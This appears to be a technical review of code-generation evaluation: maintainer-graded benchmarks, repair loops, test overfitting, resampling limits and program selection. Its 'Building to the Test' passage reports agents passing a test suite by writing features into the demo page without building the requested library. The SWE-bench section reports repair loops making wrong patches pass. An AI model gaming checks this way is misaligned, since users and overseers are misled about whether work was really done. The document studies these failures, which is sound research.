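FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin, grades patches by the standards of the projects' maintainers. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) reports that maintainers wrote 150 tasks for their own projects and spent more than 40 hours on each. For every task, they listed the conditions a change must meet before they would merge it, along with less important points of quality. A patch that misses any required condition scores zero, and any other patch gets a weighted score for the points it satisfies.

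The grading combines several methods:

- Ordinary tests check what the code does. On more open-ended tasks, a language model first adapts the tests to the names and wording in the patch, so that a correct function with an unexpected name does not fail.
- The agent's own tests run on the old code, where they have to fail. If they pass there, they do not detect the problem that the patch is supposed to fix.
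- Automatic checks limit which files the patch changes and how large it is.
- A language model reviews the quality of the code against written criteria.

Before a task enters the benchmark, its author checks for false positives by trying to get a deliberately wrong solution to pass, and then checks for false negatives by writing a correct solution that differs from the reference and seeing if it fails. Lu and colleagues claim an 81% improvement over SWE-bench Pro, but they describe it in one place as a lower false positive rate and in another as fewer misclassifications of both kinds, so it is unclear what the figure measures.

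Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, adds larger tasks and 43% more required conditions. Some of these conditions cover things that a careful developer would infer. For example, if the issue reports a bug in one part of the code and a related part has the same bug, the patch should fix both. The reference solution differs from the developers' original change in 80% of the tasks, often because reviewers found errors in how the original handled unusual cases. In one task, the original change contained a security vulnerability.

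| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 | FrontierCode 1.1 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on the newer version. This is an average quality score, not the percentage of tasks the model solved.

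A patch can score low even when the code gives correct results. One task in the first version asks for a function, `LOG_WARNING`, that prints every warning in a program. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and printed the rest directly. The output is the same, but the patch fails a required condition because the lines could end up in different places if someone later changed where `LOG_WARNING` prints. A maintainer has good reason to object, although the patch would correctly pass a test of the program's current behavior.

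When Cognition launched FrontierCode, it said it had no plans to publish the tasks, to keep them out of training data. Withholding them also makes it harder for outsiders to check the grading. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* labels version 1.1 "Not enough info".

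## Repairing code until the public tests pass

A repair loop runs a draft on the public tests, gives the model the error message if a test fails, and returns the first version that passes them all. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) tested a plain version of this loop on seven models, with up to four repairs per problem. Every model improved, by 4.9 to 17.1 points on HumanEval and by 16 to 30 points on MBPP, and most of the gain came from the first two repairs. On HumanEval, the models fixed about 77% of the programs that used an undefined name, but only about 45% of those that ran and gave a wrong output. The error message for an undefined name identifies the mistake, while a wrong output does not show which step caused it.

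These gains are probably too optimistic, because the models repaired their programs against the same tests that graded them. Some of the gain may come simply from having more attempts. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) finds that, for models with fewer than 7 billion parameters, starting again from scratch works better than repair and uses less compute. A failed program in the prompt seems to lead these models to make small edits when they need a new approach. Arimbur found a similar pattern on HumanEval. Five independent attempts did better than repair for an 8-billion-parameter model (79.9% against 76.8%), but repair did as well or better for three larger models.

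### Where CodeSIM accepts wrong code

CodeSIM, which Islam, Ali and Parvez (2025) describe in *CODESIM*, adds planning to the loop:

1. The model recalls a similar problem, writes a plan, and works through the plan by hand on a sample input. If the result is wrong, it revises the plan.
2. The model writes a program from the plan, and the system runs it on the public tests. If it passes them all, the system returns it immediately.
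3. If it fails, the model traces the program by hand on a failing test, looks for the fault and rewrites the code. The system returns the first version that passes.
4. If several repairs fail, the model starts again with a new plan. On simple problems, the system allows five plans and five repairs for each.

A wrong program can get through at step 2 or step 3. Only programs that have failed a test reach the repair prompt, which includes the warning "Do not be overconfident that the generated code is correct. It is wrong." Nothing in the loop rechecks a program that has passed.

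In one published example, a single test determines whether CodeSIM accepts a wrong program. The task, from HumanEval, is to return "the even digits between a and b", and it comes with three examples. The answer is 2, 4, 6, 8 for both 2 and 8 and 8 and 2. For 10 and 14, the answer is an empty list, because 10, 12 and 14 are even numbers but not single digits. The model planned to return every even number in the range, checked the plan only on 2 and 8, and made no changes. Its program returns 10, 12, 14 for the third example, so it would fail the public tests and go to repair. CodeSIM would have accepted the program if the task had included only the first two examples.

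Islam and colleagues also tested whether more public tests help. HumanEval has an average of 2.82 examples per problem. When they added five more from an extended version of the benchmark, CodeSIM's score with ChatGPT rose from 86% to 89%, or about five problems out of 164. The difference is small and comes from a single experiment, but we would expect it if some wrong programs had been passing the original examples. Adding five tests written by the model lowered the score to 78%.

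We can also use their main results to look for such programs. The table shows each model's scores on HumanEval's base tests and HumanEval+'s extended tests, both when the model writes one program directly and when it is used inside CodeSIM.

| Model | Base tests: direct → CodeSIM | Gain | Extended tests: direct → CodeSIM | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.2% → 95.1% | 4.9 | 82.3% → 87.2% | 4.9 |
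| Gemma 2 9B | 64.0% → 82.9% | 18.9 | 56.1% → 72.6% | 16.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57.3% → 90.2% | 32.9 | 52.4% → 76.2% | 23.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.1% → 79.9% | 37.8 | 39.0% → 61.2% | 22.2 |

CodeSIM helped every model on both suites, but for the two Llama models much of the gain disappeared under the stricter tests. Some of HumanEval's base tests repeat the examples in the prompt, so a system that repairs its code until the examples pass has already passed some of the grading tests. The weak public tests and the weak grading tests therefore miss many of the same faults.

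### Why repaired programs are wrong more often

Suppose a system attempts 100 problems and its first drafts are right for 50 of them. Of the 50 wrong drafts, 10 pass the public tests, so the system accepts 60 programs, of which 17% are wrong. The model then tries to repair the other 40 drafts. These problems are harder on average, and it fixes only 10. If the tests again miss 20% of wrong programs, 6 of the remaining 30 also pass. The system therefore accepts 16 repaired programs, of which 38% are wrong.

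Repair still helped, raising the number of correct programs from 50 to 60. But a repaired program that passes the tests deserves less trust than a first draft that passes the same tests.

Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) give real figures in *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation*. Their tasks require a program that does its job and also resists an attack, such as a disguised web address. They graded the first drafts without repair, then repaired those same drafts, so any difference comes from the repairs. The table covers 465 runs, and its second row is the third minus the first.

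| | Passed the public tests | Of these, failed the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| First drafts | 213 | 12 (5.6%) |
| Programs that passed only after repair | 147 | 37 (25.2%) |
| All accepted programs | 360 | 49 (13.6%) |

Repair fixed 83 runs that had failed the hidden tests and broke 3 that had passed them. It also quadrupled the number of wrong programs that passed the public tests. The runs cover only 31 tasks, repeated with several models, so the percentages are rough.

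The loop also did not repair wrong first drafts that passed the public tests. In one set of 55 runs, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was given the public tests before it wrote any code, and every draft passed them. The system therefore made no repairs, although five of the programs failed the hidden tests. A larger repair budget would not have changed this.

### DryRUN, a system without public tests

In April 2026, Silva and Perera tested whether a coding system needs public tests at all. They took 80 LiveCodeBench problems published after March 2025 (37 hard, 25 medium and 18 easy). A language model replaced the examples in each problem with a description of the input and output formats, and the researchers checked the results by hand. One problem, for instance, asks how many numbers in a range have a digit product divisible by their digit sum. In place of examples, the new version specifies two integers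 separated by a space as input and a single integer as output.

Their system, DryRUN, never runs the code. The model writes a plan and revises it twice without feedback, then writes a program. Next, it invents an input, traces the program on it line by line, updates the plan and rewrites the program. It does this twice, whether or not the trace reveals a fault, then polishes the code.

Silva and Perera compared DryRUN with CodeSIM, which had the public tests, and with direct generation, in which the model writes one program without planning or repair. They used GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, both at minimal reasoning effort, and ran each method three times. The figures after ± are standard deviations across those runs.

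| Method | GPT-5-mini, all problems | GPT-5-mini, hard | Gemini 3 Flash, all problems | Gemini 3 Flash, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, with examples | 40.8% ± 1.9 | 20.7% ± 4.1 | 60.4% ± 1.9 | 41.4% ± 4.1 |
| Direct, without examples | 46.3% ± 4.5 | 27.9% ± 3.1 | 62.9% ± 0.7 | 41.4% ± 3.1 |
| CodeSIM | 64.2% ± 7.5 | 41.4% ± 9.5 | 74.6% ± 1.9 | 57.7% ± 4.1 |
| DryRUN | 67.5% ± 2.5 | 53.2% ± 5.6 | 69.6% ± 3.1 | 49.6% ± 1.6 |

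DryRUN solved about three more problems out of 80 than CodeSIM with GPT-5-mini, and CodeSIM solved about four more with Gemini 3 Flash. These differences are small. The standard deviation ranges overlap for GPT-5-mini and just meet, at 72.7%, for Gemini 3 Flash. They also leave out the uncertainty from using only 80 problems, which is about 5 percentage points for a single score near 70%. Silva and Perera reasonably describe the two systems as comparable. DryRUN also used fewer tokens (short pieces of text), about 28,600 per problem compared with 41,000 for CodeSIM.

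Removing the examples slightly raised the direct scores of both models, which Silva and Perera take as evidence that models don't need examples to understand a problem. Earlier, *CodeT* (2022) reported that three early OpenAI models did about as well or better on their first attempt at HumanEval without the examples, but did better with the examples when given 10 or 100 attempts.

The new result is hard to interpret because the rewritten problems also had clearer format descriptions. Removing the examples might have hurt a model's performance while the clearer descriptions improved it by more. Testing a version with both the examples and the clearer descriptions would separate the two effects.

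### What the overconfidence gap measures

Silva and Perera suggest that DryRUN could match CodeSIM because CodeSIM relies on weak public tests. They cite the overconfidence gap as evidence. With both models, CodeSIM had more programs on the hard problems that passed the public tests but failed the hidden ones than any other method did.

A large gap does not necessarily mean that the public tests did any harm. CodeSIM keeps working until its program passes the public tests, so more of its programs will pass them, including more of the wrong ones. Suppose two systems attempt the same 37 problems, with these invented results:

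| | Repairs until the public tests pass | Does not use the public tests |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the public tests | 30 | 24 |
| Right | 20 | 19 |
| Passes the public tests but is wrong | 10 | 5 |
| Fails the public tests | 7 | 13 |
| All wrong programs | 17 | 18 |

The first system has nearly twice the overconfidence gap of the second (27% versus 14%), but it solves one more problem. The second system's gap is smaller mainly because more of its wrong programs fail the public tests. The gap counts only wrong programs that pass those tests, so a system that failed every public test would have no gap.

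With Gemini 3 Flash, CodeSIM had a larger gap than DryRUN but also solved more of the hard problems, about 21 of 37 compared with 18. In Liang and colleagues' figures, repair also increased both the number of correct programs and the number of wrong ones that passed.

The results for GPT-5-mini fit Silva and Perera's explanation better. CodeSIM had the larger gap and solved about 15 of the hard problems, compared with 20 for DryRUN. Stopping too early may have contributed to this result, but the gap alone cannot show that it did. A direct test would apply DryRUN's two rounds of tracing and revision to the programs that CodeSIM accepts, then count how many change from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong.

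The gap still helps someone decide whether to trust a program. In the invented example, 67% of the first system's passing programs are correct, compared with 79% of the second's. The first system gives its user more correct programs but less warning about the wrong ones.

A similar problem arises whenever researchers compare scores on visible and hidden cases, because the hidden cases may simply be harder. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, warns of this and, where possible, compares the agents' drop in score with that of a fixed reference design. On a task about concrete buildings, the agents' score dropped by 0.107 more than the reference design's on the benchmark's reward scale, but about half of that excess was related to the size of the buildings. To check the overconfidence gap in a comparable way, researchers could take programs written without the public tests,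 keep those that happen to pass them, and count how many are wrong.

### Other differences between CodeSIM and DryRUN

CodeSIM and DryRUN also differ in ways that have little to do with public tests. DryRUN polishes its final code and always revises its plan, while CodeSIM revises its plan only if a trace fails. Silva and Perera added DryRUN's parts one at a time and measured GPT-5-mini's score on the hard problems.

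| Parts included | Score on hard problems |
|---|---|
| Direct generation, without examples | 27.9% |
| Adding a plan | 43.2% |
| Adding two plan revisions | 48.7% |
| Adding two rounds of tracing invented inputs | 49.6% |
| Adding a final polish | 53.2% |

Most of the improvement came from planning. Tracing invented inputs, DryRUN's substitute for public tests, added 0.9 points, or a third of a problem per run. The score was already above CodeSIM's 41.4% with only a plan and two revisions. Planning may also have helped more than usual because the models ran at minimal reasoning effort. A model that reasons at length before answering may already do much of this planning.

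Silva and Perera noticed another weakness in CodeSIM. Some public tests involve calculations that a model cannot easily do by hand, such as repeated arithmetic with very large numbers. In one case, the model listed the steps, noted that the test had failed and concluded that the program was wrong, without finding the fault. For the same problem, DryRUN's model invented a list of four small numbers and completed the trace. CodeSIM had difficulty here because the model could not use a failed test, not because a wrong program had passed a weak one.

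DryRUN depends on a capable model. With Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, it solved 6 of the 18 easy problems, while CodeSIM solved 13. The small model often ignored instructions and made syntax errors, and DryRUN never ran the code to catch those errors.

### Overfitting in software repositories

In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) studied repair loops on 449 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which are now well behind the best models. Issues rarely come with a runnable test, so a model wrote one for each issue. These tests could therefore be wrong as well as weak.

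Claude's first patch passed the model-written test on 229 tasks, but 50 of those patches (21.8%) failed the benchmark's hidden tests. For GPT-4o, 58 of 176 (33.0%) failed. The remaining tasks went through a loop of up to 15 rounds, in which the model could change either the patch or the test. With Claude, the loop produced 22 more passing patches, but 14 of them were wrong.

The 22 patches are worse than the first 229 partly because they come from harder tasks, as in the invented example with 100 problems. At least 12 of the 14 wrong patches had been wrong before the loop started, so repair mostly didn't break them. It made them pass a test whose failure had been a correct, or at least useful, sign of a problem. Of the 8 right patches, one had already been right before repair, and the loop broke two other patches that had been right, so the net gain was five solved tasks.

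Ahmed and colleagues then tried hiding information from the model, in case it was fitting its patches too closely to the test.

| What the model saw during repair | Claude: passed after repair | Of these, wrong | GPT-4o: passed after repair | Of these, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test and extra debugging information | 22 | 14 | 22 | 13 |
| Extra debugging information only | 18 | 13 | 17 | 12 |
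| Neither | 14 | 8 | 16 | 11 |

Hiding the test reduced the number of wrong patches that passed, but also the number of correct ones. In every version, more than half of the repaired patches were wrong, and the counts are too small to show which version was best.

In the final experiment, the loop used the benchmark's own tests for the issue. These tests check the requested change accurately but don't cover the rest of the program. Of the patches that passed them, 5.8% of Claude's and 11.3% of GPT-4o's still broke other behavior covered by the project's existing tests.

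Newer agents have overfit in a different way. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked agents using Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 to rebuild an interactive data table as a reusable library, a package of code that other programs can call. The 222 tests operated the table through a demonstration page. Agents without access to the tests built real but incomplete libraries that passed 148 to 189 of them. Eleven of the 12 runs with access to the tests passed 221 or all 222, and the agent in the twelfth never ran them.

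In seven of those 11 runs, the agent had written some of the table's features directly into the demonstration page, and the library's version was unused or missing. One GPT-5.5 run produced no library at all. In another, the researchers disabled the library's code for resizing columns, and all 29 resizing tests still passed. This happened even though the agents could not see the test code, only the names of the tests and whether each passed. The table worked, but the user had asked for a library, and the tests did not check for one.

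### Whether benchmarks should drop public tests

Silva and Perera ask whether benchmarks should stop providing public tests. They argue that good examples take a lot of work to write, that weak ones mislead coding systems, and that developers rarely have examples with known answers before a program exists. A benchmark that always supplies examples may favor systems that would do worse in practice. However, Silva and Perera do not think their results are enough to justify removing the tests.

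The main argument for keeping the examples is that they clarify what the user wants. In the task about even digits, the example with 10 and 14 settles a question that the description leaves open. *Artificial or Just Artful?* (Ben Sghaier, Delcourt and Sahraoui, 2025) tested five models on 148 hard tasks with short descriptions. Showing the models about half of the grading tests raised their first-attempt scores from 15.5–24.4% to 29.1–42.6%. Some of this gain may come from overfitting to the visible tests, but a program also had to pass the hidden half. The contrast with DryRUN's direct results suggests that examples matter most when the description is short or vague.

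Tests already in a repository also help. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), agents worked through a series of requests in the same project. Leaving the tests from earlier requests in place raised the scores of GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 by 4 to 5 points. The agents could see from these tests when they had broken existing behavior, and could also learn names and conventions that later hidden tests assumed. Some of the gain from knowing those names and conventions may reflect a closer match to the hidden tests rather than better code.

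Showing a model the public tests can also lower the share of its programs that pass the hidden tests. Liang and colleagues compared prompts with and without the public tests in nine combinations of model and benchmark. Including the tests raised that share by 19.3 percentage points on average, but lowered it in two of the nine combinations.

This evidence supports changing the stopping rule more than removing the tests. A failed public test is strong evidence of a fault if the test is correct, and an unusual test case can reveal what the model missed. A pass is much weaker evidence that the code is correct, but a system can keep looking for faults after one. For example, *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026) trains a second model to read a repaired program and write a new test that breaks it. Silva and Perera suggest running DryRUN's invented inputs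 and comparing the real outputs with the model's traces, since any mismatch would reveal a misunderstanding by the model.

Benchmarks could also grade each system twice on the same problems, once with access to the public tests and once without, keeping the format descriptions identical. The difference between the two scores would measure how much the system depends on the tests.

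## Sampling many programs until one passes

A system can ask the model for many independent programs and keep one that passes the public tests, instead of repairing a failed program. Li and colleagues did this with AlphaCode, generating up to a million programs per problem. To make the programs more varied, they asked for half in Python and half in C++ and put randomly chosen topics and difficulty ratings in the prompt.

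### How AlphaCode chose ten programs

AlphaCode could submit at most ten programs per problem, partly because contests penalize wrong submissions. A system that could submit everything would also be using the hidden tests as its filter. AlphaCode therefore had to reduce a million programs to ten:

1. It ran every program on the example tests in the problem statement and discarded those that failed. On average, 0.73% of the largest model's programs passed, or about 7,300 out of a million. For about 8% of the problems, none did.
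2. A second model wrote new test inputs. AlphaCode ran up to 8,192 of the remaining programs on 50 of these inputs and grouped the programs that gave the same outputs. This step needs no oracle, because it only compares the programs with one another.
3. It submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest group.

Many of the surviving programs do the same thing in different code, so ten picked at random could all make the same mistake. Li and colleagues suggest that starting with the largest group works because correct programs tend to behave alike, while incorrect ones can fail in many ways. Grouping raised the largest model's score on the validation problems from 31.8% to 34.2%.

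The share of programs passing the public tests that are actually right varies widely from problem to problem. In one trial on ten Codeforces contests, without the limit of ten submissions, AlphaCode solved 22 problems, and its first choice was right for 11 of them. For another of the 22, which Codeforces rates as easy, it tried 359 wrong programs before a right one. When almost all of a million samples are wrong, thousands of them pass even fairly strict public tests.

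### A limit that more samples cannot raise

As shown earlier, if a share p of a model's programs for a task is right and a share f of the wrong ones passes, a passing program is right with probability p / (p + (1 − p)f). This probability doesn't depend on the number of samples, because a new sample's chances of being right, or of being wrong and still passing, are the same however many failed before it. Drawing more samples makes it more likely that some program passes, but the first one to pass is no more likely to be right.

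Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact chance of ending up with a right program after at most N samples. If the tests accept every correct program, it is

(p / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ), where s = p + (1 − p)f

Here s is the chance that a single sample passes. With p = 0.4 and f = 0.3, the result is 40% for one sample, 57% for two and 68% for five, and it never exceeds 69%. Choosing at random among all the programs that pass gives the same result as taking the first. A system can exceed this limit only by using information beyond the test results, as AlphaCode did when it compared the programs' behavior.

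Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, point out that no amount of computation can remove this limit. They consider false negatives less of a problem, because a system can sample another program when the tests reject a correct one. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) makes the same distinction after an audit of its own grading checks. The audit found 24 defects that rejected good work and 2 that accepted bad work.

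That reasoning works for a proof checker, which never accepts a wrong proof. If the tests also let wrong programs through, false negatives lower the limit. Suppose the tests in the example above reject half of the correct programs. The chance that a passing program is correct then falls from 69% to 53%, because half as many correct programs pass while just as many wrong ones do.

### A mix of easy and hard tasks

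The tasks in a benchmark or a day's work vary in difficulty, and sampling many programs changes which tasks produce a passing one. Suppose 90% of the model's programs are right on 70 easy tasks, and 1% are right on 30 hard tasks. On every task, 5% of the wrong programs pass the tests. The system returns the first program that passes, or nothing if none does.

| Samples allowed per task | Right programs returned | Wrong programs returned | Share of returned programs that are wrong | Right minus wrong |
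|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.3 | 1.8 | 3% | 61.5 |
| 2 | 69.6 | 3.3 | 4% | 66.3 |
| 5 | 70.9 | 7.0 | 9% | 64.0 |
| 10 | 71.9 | 11.8 | 14% | 60.1 |
| Unlimited | 74.7 | 25.3 | 25% | 49.3 |

The tests are equally good in every row. The share of wrong programs rises because nearly all the easy tasks are finished within two samples, so almost every later pass comes from a hard task. Only 17% of the programs that pass on a hard task are correct (0.01 / 0.0595).

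Going from one sample to unlimited sampling adds 11.4 right programs and 23.5 wrong ones, so one sample is better than unlimited sampling if a wrong program does more than about half as much harm as a right one does good. If the harm and the good are equal, two samples are better than either one or unlimited sampling, as the last column shows. Once the easy tasks are finished, more sampling adds about one right program for every five wrong ones, so continuing is worthwhile only if a wrong program does less than a fifth as much harm as a right one does good.

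A user who sees only the test results would not notice any of this. They would see the number of tasks with a passing program rise from 65 to 100, which looks like a large improvement.

### Weaker models reach a lower limit

Stroebl and colleagues measured the limit for models including GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Code Llama and Cohere's Command models. They collected at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. They used each benchmark's original tests as the filter, then ran the extended EvalPlus tests to check which of the passing programs were correct. They excluded tasks where the two test suites conflicted in ways that suggested faulty tests, which left 150 HumanEval tasks and 321 MBPP tasks.

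On both benchmarks, the less accurate a model was with a single sample, the more often its passing programs were wrong. For several models, passing programs were right less often than a single unfiltered program from GPT-4o, so those models could not match GPT-4o with any number of samples. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of the HumanEval tasks and 128 of the MBPP tasks, more than 10% of the passing programs were wrong, and the gap between weak and strong models was wider on these tasks.

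This result and the earlier finding that the tests let through a larger share of a strong model's wrong programs can both hold, because they concern different rates. The earlier finding is about f, the share of wrong programs that pass, while this result is about the share of passing programs that are wrong. Iyengar confirmed the earlier finding in the HumanEval data that Stroebl and colleagues released. Across 17 models, f rose almost in step with accuracy, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and has an f of 1.5%, about 12% of its passing programs are wrong. If a strong model is right 85% of the time and has an f of 31%, about 5% are wrong. The weak model's mistakes are easier to catch, but it makes so many more of them for each correct program that they make up a larger share of its passing programs.

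With unlimited sampling, hard tasks also count as much as easy ones, because some program will eventually pass the tests for each. That may be why the trend is clearer here than in the earlier comparison of CodeGen, ChatGPT and GPT-4, where each model wrote one program per task.

One of the wrong programs shows how little it takes to pass. HumanEval task 30 asks for the positive numbers in a list, and CodeGen-6B wrote:

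```python
def get_positive(l: list):
    return [int(item) for item in l if item > 0]
```

The call to `int` turns 2.5 into 2. The original tests contain only whole numbers, so the program passes them all.

Other cases are more debatable. For task 149, a program failed the extended tests because it stopped with an error when given an empty list instead of returning one. Stroebl and colleagues expect unclear task descriptions to affect weak and strong models about equally, but did not test this.

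### What a wrong program costs

In a second experiment, Stroebl and colleagues gave 1 point for a right program, subtracted 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points for a wrong program that passed, and gave 0 if no program passed. They used 200 programs per HumanEval task, shuffled their order 1,000 times, and calculated the average score for every possible limit on the number of samples. They did not subtract points for computing time, so the only reason to stop early was the risk of accepting a wrong program.

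When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best limit was five samples or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models plotted. When the harm was high enough, the best limit was zero, so the user would be better off not using the model. When the harm was low, the best limit depended on the model. Further sampling made wrong programs that passed the tests much more common for Llama 3.1 70B, but only gradually more common for the Code Llama and Command models, so their best limit was much higher. The researchers found no clear reason for this difference.

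They explain the low limits with a two-group model like the one in the example above. For Llama 3.1 8B, they classed 58% of the HumanEval tasks as easy, with 87% of programs right, and 42% as hard, with 13% right. The tests passed 25% of the wrong programs, so a passing program for a hard task is right 37% of the time. Continuing to sample on hard tasks therefore loses points if the penalty for a wrong program is more than about 0.6 times the reward for a right one. The model's best limit was three samples or fewer at penalties of 0.7, 1 and 2 times the reward.

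How much harm an undetected fault does depends on how people use the code. In security software, it may do far more harm than a correct program does good, while in a script that someone will check anyway, it may waste a few minutes. Stroebl and colleagues do not estimate this harm for any real use, so their experiment shows how the best limit on the number of samples depends on the harm, but a particular user cannot use it to decide when to stop sampling.

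Wrong programs that pass the tests may also take more work to review. The researchers asked models to follow simple style rules for naming, line length and comments. For every model and every rule, programs that passed only the original tests broke the rules more often than those that also passed the extended tests. Some of this difference may come from the tasks themselves, since wrong passes are concentrated on harder tasks, which may need longer programs.

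These models date from 2024 or earlier. People wrote the tests used as the filter, and there were more of them than the two or three examples in a typical HumanEval prompt. A system that filtered with only those examples would probably have a higher f and a lower limit. Tests written by a model could be worse still.

### Large gains, and who checked the answers

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) makes the strongest case for repeated sampling. It measures coverage, the share of problems that at least one sample solves, which is the same as pass@k for code. On SWE-bench Lite, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct's coverage rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system at the time. On CodeContests, the coverage of Gemma-2B, a small model, rose from 0.02% with one sample to 7.1% with 10,000.

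Coverage assumes that something can recognize the right answer. What did so in these experiments differed by task:

| Task | How the researchers identified a right answer | Would a user have this? |
|---|---|---|
| MiniF2F, formal mathematics | Lean, a program that checks proofs | Yes |
| CodeContests | The hidden tests | No |
| SWE-bench Lite | The tests used for grading | No |
| GSM8K and MATH, word problems | The known final answer | No |

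Only the Lean result translates directly into something a user could obtain. Brown and colleagues also count hidden tests as automatic verifiers, and conclude that higher coverage on coding tasks means better performance. But a developer with a new bug report usually has no tests for the fix. The 56% is the share of issues for which at least one of the model's 250 patches passed the grading tests. It doesn't measure whether anyone could pick out that patch without them.

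On the word problems, they also tried methods that a user could apply, taking either the most common answer or the one that a separate model scored highest. For Llama 3 8B on MATH, coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000, but accuracy with the best of these methods rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

Weak grading tests also inflate coverage more than they inflate a single-attempt score, because every extra sample is another chance for a wrong program to pass. Suppose a model cannot solve an issue, and 1% of its wrong patches pass the tests. It gets undeserved credit 1% of the time with one attempt and 92% of the time with 250 independent attempts (1 − 0.99²⁵⁰).

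Brown and colleagues noticed related faults in the benchmarks they used. On 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite issues, the tests could give different results when run twice on the same patch. In two issues, some patches left the order of a Python set to chance, much like the program for HumanEval task 58, and passed only on some runs. The results were similar after they removed the issues with unreliable tests. CodeContests had the opposite fault. Of 122 problems with Python solutions labeled correct, 35 had at least one such solution that failed the tests, so a model might need several attempts to produce a correct program that the tests would accept.

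### Choosing with tests that a user could have

More recent experiments have used one set of tests to choose a program and another to grade it. In *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026) ran a small model several times. Among the programs that passed the tests used for choosing, they kept the one to which the model gave the highest average log-probability. If none passed, they kept the one with the highest average among all the attempts. They compared Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, given eight attempts, with the 32B version, given one.

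| Benchmark | Tests used to choose | 7B, eight attempts | 32B, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | The original tests | 89.4% | 85.1% |
| MBPP+ | The original tests | 77.8% | 77.9% |
| BigCodeBench | Some of the benchmark's tests | 62.7% | 56.6% |
| LiveCodeBench | The public examples | 27.5% | 27.1% |

The 7B model matched or beat the larger one on all four benchmarks, used less than a quarter of the memory and ran faster. This is consistent with Stroebl and colleagues, who argued only that a weak model cannot catch up with a sufficiently strong one. The 3B model, with eight attempts, stayed behind the 32B model on MBPP+ and LiveCodeBench. The larger model had no filter in this comparison. LiveCodeBench was the only benchmark where the tests used to choose a program were the examples a user would normally see, and the 7B model led by 0.4 points there.

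The same paper includes Qwen3.6-27B, which is much newer than any model in the 2024 experiments.

| Benchmark | One attempt | Program chosen from 50 | At least one of 50 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 89.3% | 93.9% | 98.2% |
| MBPP+ | 77.2% | 83.6% | 88.6% |
| BigCodeBench | 26.7% | 67.0% | 70.8% |
| LiveCodeBench | 16.8% | 34.3% | 34.3% |

When at least one of the 50 programs was correct, the system usually chose a correct one. On LiveCodeBench, having to choose one program did not lower the overall score, even though the only tests were the public examples. Weak tests can therefore be good enough to pick a correct program when the model has written one.

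These scores treat a wrong program and no program as equally bad. For about 66% of the LiveCodeBench problems, none of the 50 programs was right, but the system still returned one. Only the wrong programs that passed the public examples would mislead a user, and the scores don't show how many did. Without that number, we can't tell how many attempts would be best if a wrong program counted as worse than none.

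Iyengar tested CodeContests' public tests as a filter by running 80,403 programs from two Llama 3 models and Gemma-7B on them. On most problems no wrong program passed, but on a few a large share did. More sampling is safe on problems where no wrong program passes, and the overall success rate was still rising at the largest sampling budget tested. *CP-Agent* found that a large share of the programs that passed were wrong. The two results are compatible because on hard problems, where correct programs are rare, wrong programs can make up much of what passes even if only a small share of them pass.

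When many tasks share a fixed budget, a system can stop sampling for a task once a program passes, since further samples cannot improve the expected result, and use the remaining samples on tasks that have no passing program yet. In Iyengar's simulations on CodeContests, this raised the success rate by about half a percentage point. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) simulated a system that keeps trying one question until an answer passes, and found that at intermediate budgets it got more answers right when the checker sometimes accepted wrong ones. A false pass ended the attempts on a hard question and left more of the budget for questions the model could answer. The user of such a system would also get wrong answers marked as passing.

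## The model's own tests and its own confidence

When a problem comes with only two or three examples, a system may find many programs that pass them and have no good way to choose among those programs. It can have the model write more tests, check which programs agree with one another, or ask the model to judge the programs. None of these methods requires a person to supply correct outputs, so if the model misreads the problem, the mistake can affect the check as well as the code.

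### Agreement between programs and tests

*CodeT* describes a method in which the same model writes both the programs and the tests. Some of the tests will be wrong, so CodeT does not reject a program for failing one. It groups programs that pass exactly the same tests, and scores each group by multiplying the number of programs in it by the number of tests they pass.

Suppose the task is to return the square of a number. Programs A and B multiply the number by itself, while program C adds it to itself. The model has written five tests, two of them wrong. (The counts come from an example in the paper, but the programs and values are invented.)

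| Generated test | A and B | C |
|---|---|---|
| 3 gives 9 | pass | fail |
| 0 gives 0 | pass | pass |
| 2 gives 4 | pass | pass |
| 3 gives 6 (wrong) | fail | pass |
| 1 gives 2 (wrong) | fail | pass |

Program C passes the most tests, but its group scores only 1 × 4 = 4. The group with A and B scores 2 × 3 = 6, so CodeT picks A or B.

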